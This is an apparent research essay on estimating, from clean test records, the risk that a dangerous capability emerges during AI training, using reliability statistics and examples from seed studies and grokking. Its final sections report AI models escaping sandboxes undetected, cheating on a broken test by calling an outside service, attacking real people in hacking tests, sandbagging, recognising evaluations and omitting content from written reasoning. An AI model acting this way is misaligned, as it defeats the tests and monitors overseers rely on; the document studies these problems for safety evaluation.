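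Davidson warns against reasoning that because something has lasted Y years, it will probably last about another Y. Nobody expects a month-old building to stand for just one more month, because buildings usually last much longer. (Davidson adds that half a virtual success would change the forecast to about another 2Y. The median is in fact another 3Y, which is why the Jeffreys prior reaches even odds only after sixty further doublings.)

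A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's framework, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone to give it a probability that governs all the later ones. For a training run, the first doubling is at least well defined. But starting the count at 10^20 operations is still arbitrary, and it makes the record look better than it is. If a model below 10^23 operations is too weak to have the capability under any circumstances, its tests were certain to come back clean. Only the last ten doublings then count as exposure, and the flat-prior risk for the next doubling is 9.1%. A developer who wants credit for earlier tests should be able to explain how such a small model might have failed them.

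### Rising and falling hazards

Even with an agreed clock and start point, the hazard rate need not be constant. A standard model for failure times is the Weibull distribution, which has the survival function

S(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β)

The scale η is the exposure by which about 63% of units have failed. The hazard falls over time if the shape β is below 1 and rises if it is above 1.

The cumulative hazard is H(t) = (t/η)^β, and twenty clean doublings support a 95% upper bound of 3.00 on H(20) whatever the shape. If the run continues for a further 10% of its exposure, to 22 doublings, the cumulative hazard grows by a factor of 1.1^β. The 95% bound on the chance of onset in that stretch is therefore

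1 − exp(−3.00 × (1.1^β − 1))

Measuring exposure as t^β makes the hazard constant again, and a flat prior on that constant gives a forecast of 1 − (t/(t + s))^β.

| Shape β | Hazard | 95% bound, next two doublings | Flat prior, next two doublings | Flat prior, next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls | 14% | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| 1 | Constant | 26% | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 3 | Rises | 63% | 25% | 14% |

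The choice of shape therefore determines how much exposure each doubling adds. With a shape of 3, the 20 doublings so far count as 20³, or 8,000, units of exposure, and the next two add another 2,648, about a third more. The start point also matters more when the shape is high. Counting from 10^23 instead of 10^20 raises the risk of the next doubling from 4.8% to 9.1% at a constant hazard, and from 14% to 25% with a shape of 3.

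### Weibayes

Reliability engineers face this problem whenever a part that could wear out has not yet failed. Their usual answer, called Weibayes, is to take the shape from somewhere else. Abernethy (2023), in *The New Weibull Handbook*, recounts that engineers at the aircraft-engine maker Pratt & Whitney developed it and that others invented it independently at about the same time. Nelson, a statistician at General Electric, set out the estimates and confidence limits in 1985 for cases with few or no failures where similar data supply a value for the shape. With no failures, the method works as follows:

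1. Take the shape β from earlier failures of similar parts.
2. Raise each unit's running time to the power β and add up the results. This is the total time on test, measured on the clock that makes the hazard constant.
3. Divide the sum by 3.00 and take the βth root, which gives a 95% lower bound on the scale η.
4. Put β and this bound into the Weibull formula to get an upper bound on the chance of failure by any given age.

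ReliaWiki's *1P-Weibull with Zero Failure Data* applies the method to 64 units that had run for times between 500 and 4,000 without a failure. With a shape of 2, the lower bound on η is 10,250. (The page prints the last exponent as β, but only 1/β gives this figure.) A shape of 1 would give a bound of about 41,600, and a shape of 3 would give about 6,700.

In JMP's *Weibayes Example for Data with No Failures*, a tutorial for a statistics program, thirty units have run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the analyst wants the chance of failure by 2,000 hours. The program cannot estimate the Weibull shape parameter without failures, so the analyst enters 1.5, which the tutorial describes only as appropriate for the example. The 95% upper bound on the chance of failure is then 25%. A shape of 1 would have given 18%, and a shape of 3 would have given 55%.

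Weibayes treats the shape parameter as known instead of giving it a prior distribution, despite the method's name, so its bounds ignore uncertainty in that parameter. Minitab's *How to perform a reliability analysis with few or no failures* states that the bounds assume the historical values are accurate.

A record without failures cannot show that the assumed shape β is wrong. The likelihood of the clean run is exp(−(20/η)^β), which approaches 1 for any β as η grows, so every shape can fit the record equally well. More clean runs, even of different lengths, do not help, because a large enough η makes all of them nearly certain to stay clean.

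Even a few failures can leave the future failure rate very uncertain. *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues, 2022) describes a US Navy stock of about 20,000 missiles, of which 1,940 had been fired. Three rocket motors had failed catastrophically, and the engineers feared that the rest were about to wear out. The best-fitting shape parameter was 8.1, which would mean that the hazard rises very steeply, but the shape is below 4 for most ways in which equipment fails in the field. The 95% interval for the share of motors that would fail by age twenty ran from 2.3% to 99.99%.

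The Navy's engineers believed that repeated heating and cooling damaged the motors, but nobody had recorded how many cycles each motor had gone through, so the analysis used age instead. Motors of the same age had gone through different numbers of cycles, which should have spread out the failure ages and lowered the shape parameter. That made the estimate of 8.1 even more surprising.

Tian and colleagues recommend using engineering knowledge to restrict the shape while leaving the scale open. If a part fails by wearing out, its shape must be above 1, and experience with the same kind of failure in the same material can narrow the range further. For AI models, similar experience would have to come from other training runs in which onset occurred.

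### When a clean test raises the risk

In all the forecasts so far, a longer clean record lowers the estimated risk in the next doubling, even with a rising hazard. At a shape of 3, the flat-prior risk falls from 25% after ten clean doublings to 14% after twenty, because the longer record is also evidence that the scale η is large.

The opposite happens if the developer is confident that onset must come by a certain point. Suppose it is equally likely to come at any doubling between 10^20 and 10^30 operations, a range of 33.2 doublings. Each clean test rules out part of the range, and the same total probability is then spread over what is left. If E is the length of the range, the chance of onset in the next stretch s after a clean exposure t is

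s/(E − t)

| Compute reached with a clean record | Risk of the next doubling, onset by 10^30 | Risk of the next doubling, flat prior on a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 3.0% | – |
| 10^22 | 3.8% | 13% |
| 10^24 | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| 10^26 | 7.5% | 4.8% |
| 10^28 | 15% | 3.6% |
| 10^29 | 30% | 3.2% |

The same reasoning applies to a bus that is certain to come within the hour. If it hasn't come after fifty minutes, it is more likely to come in the next minute than it was to come in the first.

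On this model, the risk depends only on how much of the range remains, so it doesn't matter where the count begins. The risk of the twenty-first doubling is 15% if the range ends at 10^28 and 2.2% if it ends at 10^40. Counting operations instead of doublings lowers the risk here, whereas with a constant hazard rate it raised the risk to 50%. If onset is equally likely at any single operation up to 10^30, the risk of the next doubling is 0.01%, because nearly all of the probability lies far beyond the present run.

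Davidson's rule cannot represent a belief of this kind, as the report's appendix shows with a similar example. Suppose that AGI needs at least 10^20 operations and has a 90% chance of needing no more than 10^40. If each tenfold increase is a trial and there is one virtual success, the rule puts more than half of the probability below 10^23. The distribution has such a long tail that leaving only 10% beyond 10^40 requires a high chance of early success. For such cases, Davidson recommends a log-uniform distribution, which makes every doubling within the range equally likely, as in the table.

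Few developers would be certain that onset will come by 10^30, but the risk of onset in the next doubling can rise even without that certainty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the run would not reach the threshold by 10^30, and the other 50% is spread evenly over the doublings in the range. At the start, the risk of onset in the next doubling is 1.5%. After twenty clean doublings, that risk has risen to 2.2%, even though the chance of onset anywhere in the rest of the range has fallen from 50% to 28%.

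### What would justify each model

Counting operations makes sense if onset depends on a chance event that is equally likely at every training step. For example, the capability might depend on a few rare documents scattered at random through the training data, so that the second half of the data is as likely to contain them as the first. A 50% risk for the next doubling would still depend on the flat prior, and an estimate of how common such documents are, if available, would be a better basis.

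Counting doublings makes sense if models improve by a similar amount each time compute doubles. A constant hazard per doubling then means that a model that has not yet crossed the threshold is equally likely to cross it during the next doubling, whether that doubling starts at 10^21 or 10^26 operations. This is hard to believe for a capability such as doing a researcher's whole job, which is surely beyond the smallest models. The assumption is more plausible over a short range of compute in which the model already has most of the necessary skills.

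A rising hazard is reasonable if the capability has several components that the model acquires separately. Davidson examined a version of this for AGI, in which success requires several independent achievements. The hazard starts very low, climbs, and eventually declines slowly. Davidson held the chance of success within the first century of research fixed and increased the number of achievements from one to a hundred. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 6.9% because less of the probability fell in the early decades.

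A falling hazard would make sense if runs differ from the outset, with some crossing the threshold early and most of the others never crossing it. It would also make sense if progress levels off as a model of fixed size runs out of capacity. A developer could check for levelling off by measuring how fast the model is still improving.

The bounded model requires a reason to think that a certain amount of compute is enough, and general arguments are a poor source of one. Davidson considered two speculative hypotheses that tie AGI to computation in nature. The chance of success reaches 50% at 10^24 operations under the first, roughly what a human brain performs by the age of 30, and at 10^41 under the second, an estimate for the whole of animal evolution. The running example passed the first figure long ago and is fifteen orders of magnitude short of the second. A trend in the AI model's own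 test scores would be a better basis for estimating how much compute is enough.

A developer who finds more than one of these models plausible can average them, as Davidson does, and update the weights using the run's record. Suppose the developer starts with equal weights on the bounded model ending at 10^30 and on Davidson's rule with a first-doubling probability of 1/100 and one virtual success. The chance of twenty clean doublings was 40% under the first model and 83% under the second, so the clean record changes the weights to 32% and 68%. The risk in the next doubling is 7.6% under the first model and 0.83% under the second, which averages to 3.0% with the new weights. The average risk in the first doubling was 2.0%, so the risk has risen even though the weights have shifted towards the lower-risk model.

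The flat prior cannot be included in such an average. It spreads probability evenly over an infinite range of hazard rates, so it gives no definite probability that the run would stay clean, and the record cannot raise or lower its weight in the average. A developer who wants to use the evidence to help choose between models has to state complete priors before the run begins.

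## Can other training runs supply independent evidence?

A clean run counts as one trial of a stretch of training as long as the run itself, however often the developer tests it. Further trials must come from other runs. A true replication is a separate run whose onset point is another draw from the same distribution, as when a developer repeats a recipe with new random starting values. If such runs all stay clean for twenty doublings, the exact bound for independent trials applies, with each run as one trial. The 95% upper bound on the chance that the next run reaches the threshold within twenty doublings is then 95% after one run, 63% after three and 5% after 59. This bound requires no assumption about the clock or the shape of the hazard, because every run covers all twenty doublings, but it does not apply to training beyond them.

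### Counting trials that come in clusters

Medical and educational researchers have a similar problem when they sample many patients from a few practices or many students from a few classes. They divide the number of observations by a "design effect", which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives as 1 + r(m − 1). For n tests in clusters of m, the effective number of trials is therefore

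n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between results from the same cluster. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different clusters, and 1 if they are always identical. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that when r is 1, measuring more than one member of each cluster has no advantage.

Suppose a developer trains three models for twenty doublings each, tests each model twenty times and gets sixty clean results.

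| Correlation r within a run | Effective number of trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.049 |
| 0.1 | 20.7 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.63 |

If models keep the capabilities they acquire, the last row applies, because a clean final test implies that the run's other nineteen tests were clean too. The rows in between are approximate because the formula comes from the variance of an average, while the probability of a clean record also depends on the kind of dependence, even for the same r. For example, if each run had a 50% chance of giving the same result on all twenty tests and otherwise gave independent results, r would be 0.5 but the bound would be 0.27.

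The correlation r cannot be estimated from a record with no failures. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* pools three trials in which young children had repeated applications of varnish and none had a related adverse event. Without any events, the researchers could not estimate how strongly results for the same child were correlated, so they calculated upper bounds on the risk assuming correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

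Runs can form clusters too, since all runs of one recipe share an architecture and a source of data. This does not matter if the claim is about the next run of that recipe. If the claim is about a new recipe, the old runs form a single cluster and count as at most 1/r trials, however many there are. At r = 0.5 the limit is two trials, so the bound cannot fall below 78%.

### What happens when researchers change only the seed

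A random seed is a number that fixes a run's starting values and usually the order of its data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied how much the seed matters. They trained 45 new models from the Pythia family and added the five existing ones, which gave ten seeds at each of five sizes. Each run had 154 checkpoints.

The runs were very similar. Accuracy began to improve at around step 1,000 for every size and seed, and only two of the fifty runs had unusual final scores. Agreement on individual questions was weaker. Models that differed only in their seed ended at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

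*PolyPythias* mostly measures averages over many questions. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* uses the same family of runs to track individual abilities, such as finishing a repeated string, and finds much more variation. Some of the smaller models never learned to finish the string, so their records are in effect right-censored. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

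Averages are not always stable across seeds. Three seeds in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gave average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when the data order stayed the same.

The largest experiments of this kind used toy tasks. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to count or add, with 250 seeds at each size for counting and 200 for addition, and tested them on longer sequences than they had seen in training. At many sizes the scores had two peaks, one for models that had learned a method that worked on longer sequences and one for models that had not. As model size increased, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common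 score jumped at the size where successes began to outnumber failures. A researcher who trained one model per size could therefore have mistaken a gradual change in probability for a sharp threshold.

Training large models from scratch 80 times was too expensive, so the researchers made 80 copies of a half-billion-parameter model, reset the last attention layer and output layer of each to random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies again split into two groups. One scored near zero because it had not learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Copies of a model three times as large did not split. Because the copies shared nearly all their original training, the experiment shows that chance can decide whether a model relearns a format, but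 it shows much less about how full training runs would differ.

When every run does reach the threshold, the timing often varies only modestly. The studies here mostly concern small networks:

- *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) repeats ten configurations with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the onset time was typically 8% of the mean and at most 18%, in a configuration where chance could decide whether onset came at all within the time allowed.
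- *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds little variation over three seeds in the onset of induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns.
- In *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), onset over three seeds came at 10,867 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 3,349, or 31%.

Even 31% more training is less than half a doubling. If seeds moved onset in a frontier run by that little, ten runs of one recipe could all test clean at twenty doublings and all cross the threshold during the twenty-first. Repeating a recipe would then provide a good deal of evidence about that recipe at that length, but almost none about the next doubling.

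However, three seeds can easily miss an exception. In *Eddeep* (2026), a medical-imaging study, six runs of one model began with a plateau that ended after 4 to 12 epochs (passes through the training data) for most seeds but after 47 for one. A random three of those six runs would have a 50% chance of excluding the slow one. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) uses three or four seeds per comparison and treats its 95% ranges as descriptions of the sample, because three seeds allow only ten distinct resamples.

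### Combining clean runs with runs that reached the threshold

Clean runs alone cannot reveal the shape of the hazard, but runs in which onset occurred can. A hierarchical model uses both, in the same way as the methods for similar equipment that Atwood and Vaurio review. With a Weibull hazard, one version works like this:

1. Every run i has its own scale η_i, because some recipes need more training than others.
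2. The scales come from a common distribution, whose centre and spread the analyst estimates from all the runs.
3. All runs share one shape β.
4. A run with onset between tests at a and b contributes S(a) − S(b) to the likelihood, and a run that is still clean at c contributes S(c).

Weibayes takes β from another source and treats it as known. Here, the runs that crossed the threshold provide an estimate of β and its uncertainty. Including the clean runs keeps the estimated onset from being too early.

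*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) provides suitable data from small models learning modular arithmetic. In grokking, a model memorises its training examples first and starts to answer unseen ones correctly only much later. The researchers tested each run every 200 epochs and counted it as having grokked at the first test with more than 95% accuracy on unseen examples. They treated runs that had not reached that threshold by epoch 50,000 as censored. The last two columns below come from fitting a Weibull curve to the published averages.

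| Standard model | Runs that crossed | Average epoch of crossing | Shape β | Scale η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 8 of 25 | 37,350 | 3.3 | 67,000 |
| Two layers | 25 of 25 | 18,368 | 3.9 | 20,000 |

Leaving out the 17 clean one-layer runs would make 37,350 epochs look typical, although two thirds of the models took longer than 50,000. The eight crossings are what show that the hazard rises. At a constant hazard rate they would have come at about 23,600 epochs on average. The two kinds of model have similar shapes and very different scales, which is the pattern that the hierarchical model assumes. (Many of these models later relapsed. Of the 25 two-layer runs, 22 fell back to 95% or below at some later test, though 23 were above it at the end.)

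A developer who borrowed the shape of 3.3 would have to measure training in epochs too. Epochs rise in proportion to operations, so for the running example a flat prior would give a risk of 1 − 0.5^3.3, or 90%, for the next doubling. Modular arithmetic is a poor basis for such a forecast, but any shape taken from other runs will affect the answer this strongly. The developer therefore needs a good argument that those runs are similar to their own.

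Omitting the separate scales causes a different error. Suppose half of all recipes have a constant hazard rate of 0.2 per doubling and the other half 0.01. At the start, the average rate is 0.105. By twenty doublings, nearly all the high-risk runs have crossed, and the average rate among those still clean is 0.014. An analyst who pooled the runs would conclude that training gets safer over time, even though no run's hazard has changed.

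*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows how hard this error is to detect with one observation per case. Several analysts had concluded from how AI agents' success falls with task length that an agent's hazard of failure declines as it works. Zhao proves that the same curve could arise if the hazard within every task were constant or rising and the tasks differed in difficulty. Repeated runs of the same task can separate these explanations. In one METR dataset, repeated runs by five frontier models pointed to a rising hazard, under assumptions that could not be tested with the data. The results from a later dataset were less clear. The equivalent for training runs would be to repeat each recipe with several seeds.

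Pooling runs also provides no direct evidence about risk beyond the furthest point any of them reached. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) excludes two datasets in which observation of every subject had ended by some point, because the survival distribution after that point cannot be identified without further assumptions. Estimating the risk between 20 and 21 doublings directly would likewise require comparable runs that went past 20.

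### Are successive frontier models exchangeable?

Runs are exchangeable if swapping their labels would not change what the analyst expects of them. Before seeing any results, the analyst has no reason to expect run A to reach the threshold sooner than run B. Exchangeability is weaker than independence, since the first few results may change what the analyst expects of the rest. It is enough for pooling, because a long series of exchangeable runs behaves like independent draws from a common but unknown distribution.

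Runs of one recipe that differ only in their random seed meet this condition almost by construction, but successive frontier models do not. Each model is usually trained with more compute than the last, so their order matters. They also share data, code and methods, so a single filter on the training data could keep the dangerous capability out of a whole generation of models. Developers also change the recipe between models, often because of what they learned from the previous one.

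Such changes can matter far more than the seed. Hampton and colleagues also tested a one-layer model with different normalisation, starting values and output stage. All 25 runs of this model crossed the threshold, after 768 epochs on average, while most of the standard runs had not crossed by 50,000. The data matter too. In *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026), raising one statistic of the training documents from 3 to 16 brought the average onset forward from about 5,500 steps to 400 with one seed and from 6,100 to 400 with another. The averages for the two seeds differed by at most a factor of about 1.6 at any setting.

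An analyst can weaken the exchangeability assumption by building known differences into the statistical model. For example, the scale η might follow a trend in model size, with only the deviations from the trend treated as exchangeable. Liu (2026) does something similar for vehicles that had no failures in a short operational test. The estimate uses failures from earlier development tests, but the prior raises the failure rate because operational conditions are harsher. A developer with good reason to think that larger models reach the threshold no later than smaller ones could similarly add that as a constraint.

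### Small models in place of large ones

Nobody is likely to train a frontier model 59 times, so most replication has to use small models. Van der Wal and colleagues are optimistic about this. The way their models' internal representations developed was similar at every size, and they suggest that trends in smaller models reliably predict those in larger ones. Their largest model had 410 million parameters, though, and both unusual runs were of that size. The forty smaller runs contained none, which would support an upper bound of 7.2%, but the rate at the largest size was two in ten. (Chance could explain this. If unusual runs were equally common at all sizes, both would be of the largest size about 4% of the time.)

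In the counting task, none of the one-layer models trained by Zhao, Qin and colleagues could count much beyond the lengths seen in training, however wide the model was. About three quarters of the two-layer models succeeded. If 250 seeds of a one-layer model at one size all fail, the upper bound on the chance of success is 1.2%. That bound is correct for one-layer models, but training more of them would not have shown that models with a second layer could succeed.

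Onset also does not always come sooner in larger models. Hampton and colleagues tested a modified model that crossed the threshold in all ten runs with one layer but in none with 10, 11, 12 or 16 layers, whereas the standard model still crossed at greater depths. A prior that forced larger models to cross earlier would have been wrong for the modified model.

Small models are most useful for studying how onset varies. They can show whether the distribution of outcomes has two peaks, how much the seed matters and whether the hazard rises within a run. They are poor evidence for the level of risk in a large model, especially for a capability that no small model has. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* acknowledges this limit. Its language models all have fewer than a billion parameters, and its tasks are elementary.

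### Runs that end for a reason

Whether runs can be pooled also depends on why each one ended. Statisticians call censoring informative when the reason a run stopped is related to when the event would have occurred. Treating informatively censored runs as ordinary censored ones makes the estimated hazard rate too low, sometimes by a lot (see the first section).

If 100 runs are planned for twenty doublings and the true hazard rate is 0.05 per doubling, about 63 of them would reach the threshold. But staff might notice signs of the capability one doubling before onset and stop the run. If they do this in half of the cases, the data contain about 32 onsets in 1,230 doublings of exposure, and the estimated hazard rate is 0.026, about half the true rate. If they do it every time, the data contain no onsets in about 1,200 doublings, and the 95% upper bound on the hazard rate is 0.0025, one twentieth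 of the true rate.

Leaving runs out of the record has the same effect. If Hampton and colleagues had reported only their 17 clean one-layer runs, a reader would have calculated an upper bound of 16% on the chance of grokking within 50,000 epochs, even though 32% of the runs did so. Selection can also exaggerate the rate. For *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained 1,000 models on a simple task to study the long plateau before onset. Only 177 ended with at least 95% accuracy on unseen examples, 105 of those also had a clear plateau and a sharp rise, and the main analysis used the first 30. This selection suited their purpose and they describe it fully, but anyone who estimated a hazard rate from those 30 runs would wrongly conclude that onset always occurs and never occurs early.

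Selection can distort the shape as well. Zhao calculates that if a task with a constant hazard enters the analysis with a probability equal to the agent's chance of success, the estimated shape falls from 1 to 0.58, so the hazard appears to fall. A collection of training runs could mislead in the same direction if clean records were more likely to survive.

An analyst can ignore the stopping rule if, given everything in the record up to the time of stopping, the runs that stopped had the same hazard as the runs that continued. The likelihood then splits into one factor for the decisions to stop and another for the onset of the capability. If the first factor does not depend on the hazard rate, it does not affect the estimate.

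| Why the run ended | Can the analyst ignore the reason? |
|---|---|
| It reached its planned length | Yes |
| The money or hardware ran out | Yes, unless the budget depended on how capable the model looked |
| A test found the capability | Yes, because the run enters the likelihood as an onset |
| A related score passed a preset limit | Only if the analysis includes that score |
| Staff became worried for reasons they did not record | No |

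If the developer changes a run instead of stopping it, for instance by filtering the data after a worrying result, the record of the original run should end at the change. Training after that point follows a different recipe and starts from a partly trained model. The analysis should still include the worrying result.

When the reasons for stopping runs early are missing, the analyst can still calculate how much they might matter. Suppose 17 of 20 independent runs finished clean and staff stopped the other three early without saying why. Counting all 20 as clean gives an upper bound of 13.9%, dropping the three gives 16%, and counting them as onsets, the most pessimistic reading, gives 34%.

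## What if the tests missed a capability that was already present?

The earlier sections assumed perfect tests, but real tests produce false negatives, which are clean results for models that have the capability. A test's sensitivity, q, is the probability that it detects a capability that is present, so it misses one with probability 1 − q. The calculations below assume that there are no false positives, which are results that show a capability that is absent.

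### Independent misses and a shared cause

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model had the capability throughout five tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.8. All five tests come back clean. If the model has the capability and the misses are independent, the chance of this record is 0.2^5, or 0.00032. If the model lacks the capability, the record is certain. Bayes' theorem then gives, for a prior probability π and k clean tests,

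Pr(present | k clean tests) = π(1 − q)^k / [π(1 − q)^k + 1 − π]

which in this case is 0.000032/0.900032, or 0.004%.

Now suppose that a single cause lies behind every miss. All five tests might give the model the same software tools, for example, with a 20% chance that it cannot show the capability using those tools. Each test still has a sensitivity of 0.8, but they either all detect the capability or all miss it. The chance of five clean tests of a model with the capability is then 0.2 instead of 0.2^5, and the formula becomes

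π(1 − q) / [π(1 − q) + 1 − π] = 0.02/0.92 = 2.2%

This is about 600 times the figure for independent misses. The formula no longer includes the number of tests, so the result would be the same after one test or five hundred.

Most real cases fall in between. Let c be the chance of a shared blind spot, and let m be the chance that a test misses for reasons of its own when there is no blind spot. A model with the capability then passes k tests with probability

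c + (1 − c)m^k

More testing shrinks the second term but leaves c unchanged. The table gives the chance that the capability is present, with the sensitivity of each test fixed at 0.8 and the prior at 10%.

| Clean tests | No blind spot | c = 1% | c = 5% | c = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.44% | 0.51% | 0.81% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.11% | 0.55% | 2.2% |
| 20 | practically 0 | 0.11% | 0.55% | 2.2% |

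Even a 1% chance of a blind spot makes the risk after five tests about thirty times higher than in the independent calculation, and the next fifteen tests barely reduce it. Adding a test with different weaknesses can help. If two tests each have an independent 20% chance of being blind to the capability, both will miss it only 4% of the time, which lowers the risk to 0.44%.

### A capability that appeared during the run

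In the running example, the capability would probably not have been present from the start. If it appeared between the seventeenth and eighteenth tests, only the last three tests could have caught it. With a constant hazard rate of 0.05 per doubling, a sensitivity of 0.8 and independent misses, the chance that the latest checkpoint has the capability is 1.3%, summed over the possible onset points. About four fifths of that chance comes from onset in the final doubling, which only the last test could have detected. The developer could reduce that chance by running further independent tests on the latest checkpoint.

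If all the misses share one cause, the chance is 26%, the same as it would be after a single test at the end of the run.

A blind spot also weakens the upper bound on the hazard rate. If the tests are perfect apart from a chance c that they all miss, the probability of a clean record is

c + (1 − c) exp(−20λ)

Setting this to 0.05 gives a bound on λ of 0.15 per doubling when c is zero, 0.16 when c is 1% and 0.23 when c is 4%. Once c reaches 5%, there is no bound, because the chance of a clean record would be at least 5% even if the capability were certain to appear. Testing 59 separately trained models also gives no bound once c reaches 5%, if all their tests share the blind spot.

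### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, through prompts, tools or further training. Developers usually apply the same methods to every checkpoint, so weak elicitation can make the tests miss the same capability each time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives several reasons for retesting a model after release. The model's developer might connect it to web search or offer users fine-tuning, and outsiders might release better software for running it as an agent. Any of these changes could reveal an ability that the original tests missed.

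Refusals can also hide capabilities. For AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), testers asked models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can do. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all its episodes. When it tried, it escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm 45% of the time. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, counting refusals as failures would have lowered that rate to about 16%.

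To get around refusals, developers test versions of the model without safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests of several such "helpful-only" checkpoints alongside ordinary ones. Some did better on questions about weapons and others on hacking or autonomous work, so Anthropic counted the best score that any checkpoint achieved. Using the best score helps when one checkpoint is weak in some area, but the tests can still miss a capability if their prompts or tools fail to bring it out in any checkpoint.

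Experts can share a blind spot too. Anthropic could easily rule out its threshold for automated research when a model scored below certain levels on benchmarks, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those levels. The company therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher with current or near-future elicitation. If the 16 answers were treated as independent trials, they would put an upper bound of 17% on the share of staff who disagree. But this limits only how common an opinion is. If all 16 employees had used the model with similar tools, they could all have underestimated it for the same reason.

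### Tests that do not match the threat

A test can also miss a capability because it measures something else. Anthropic calls its rule-out tests "early proxies" for the thresholds and acknowledges that parts of the thresholds need more sophisticated measurement. A model might do badly on laboratory questions yet still be able to guide a novice through the step where novices usually fail.

Sometimes the test is simply broken. AISI once ran a hacking test that someone had accidentally set up so that no model could solve it. The mistake came to light in a dramatic way, when a model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service and triggered a security alert. If the model had given up quietly, its failure would have looked like an ordinary clean result, and repeating the test would have produced more of them. (The perfectly correlated tests in Salako and Zhao's worst case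 could likewise be tests that are too easy or faulty.)

Security measures can make tests less realistic. AISI gave agents internet access in hacking tests because real attackers would have it. Agents then used this access against real people, and AISI paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls that followed. These controls were clearly justified, but an agent with restricted access may fail at an attack it could carry out with an ordinary connection, so a clean result may not mean that the agent lacks the capability.

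### Deliberate underperformance

A model that conceals what it can do is usually said to be sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. A model might underperform in pursuit of a goal, or a dishonest developer might train it to fool evaluators. A developer could also cause sandbagging by accident, if they try to remove a dangerous capability but only hide it, or if they train a model not to refuse and the model learns to perform badly instead.

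All of these would cause shared misses, because the same tendency could affect every test. There is still little evidence that models sandbag without instructions. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a December 2025 AISI report, states that models could underperform when told to, but that there was not yet evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously.

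Tests that find no sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, may also have missed it. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that underperformance is hard to detect because it is measured against a true capability that may be unknown, so its experiment looks for a willingness to underperform. The researchers fine-tune a model on documents describing a world in which high scores on certain tests lead to retraining that makes the model much less useful, then check whether it holds back on those tests. A positive result would show that a model might sandbag under such beliefs, but not how often an ordinary model sandbags.

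Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS. This evidence is getting weaker. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. For earlier models, the figure was at most about six minutes. 凤凰网 also reports that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when instructed to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

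### Recognising a test and underperforming on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of episodes. This figure does not measure how often it underperformed, because a model that recognises a test may try harder, behave better, hide an ability or carry on as before. Of these responses, only hiding an ability would make a capability test less sensitive.

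Suppose a test always detects the capability unless the model recognises the test, in which case the model hides the capability with probability u. If the model recognises 96% of tests, their sensitivity is 1 − 0.96u. That is 100% if the model never hides the capability and 4% if it always does, so the 96% figure is of very little use for estimating sensitivity until someone measures u.

Most available measurements concern how models behave rather than what they can do, and their results are mixed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated a July 2026 incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI hacking test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated, and attacked them anyway. Believing that it was in a test did not stop the model from showing a dangerous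 capability in these cases. But the investigation began with an attack that someone noticed, and a model that held back would not have caused an incident to investigate.

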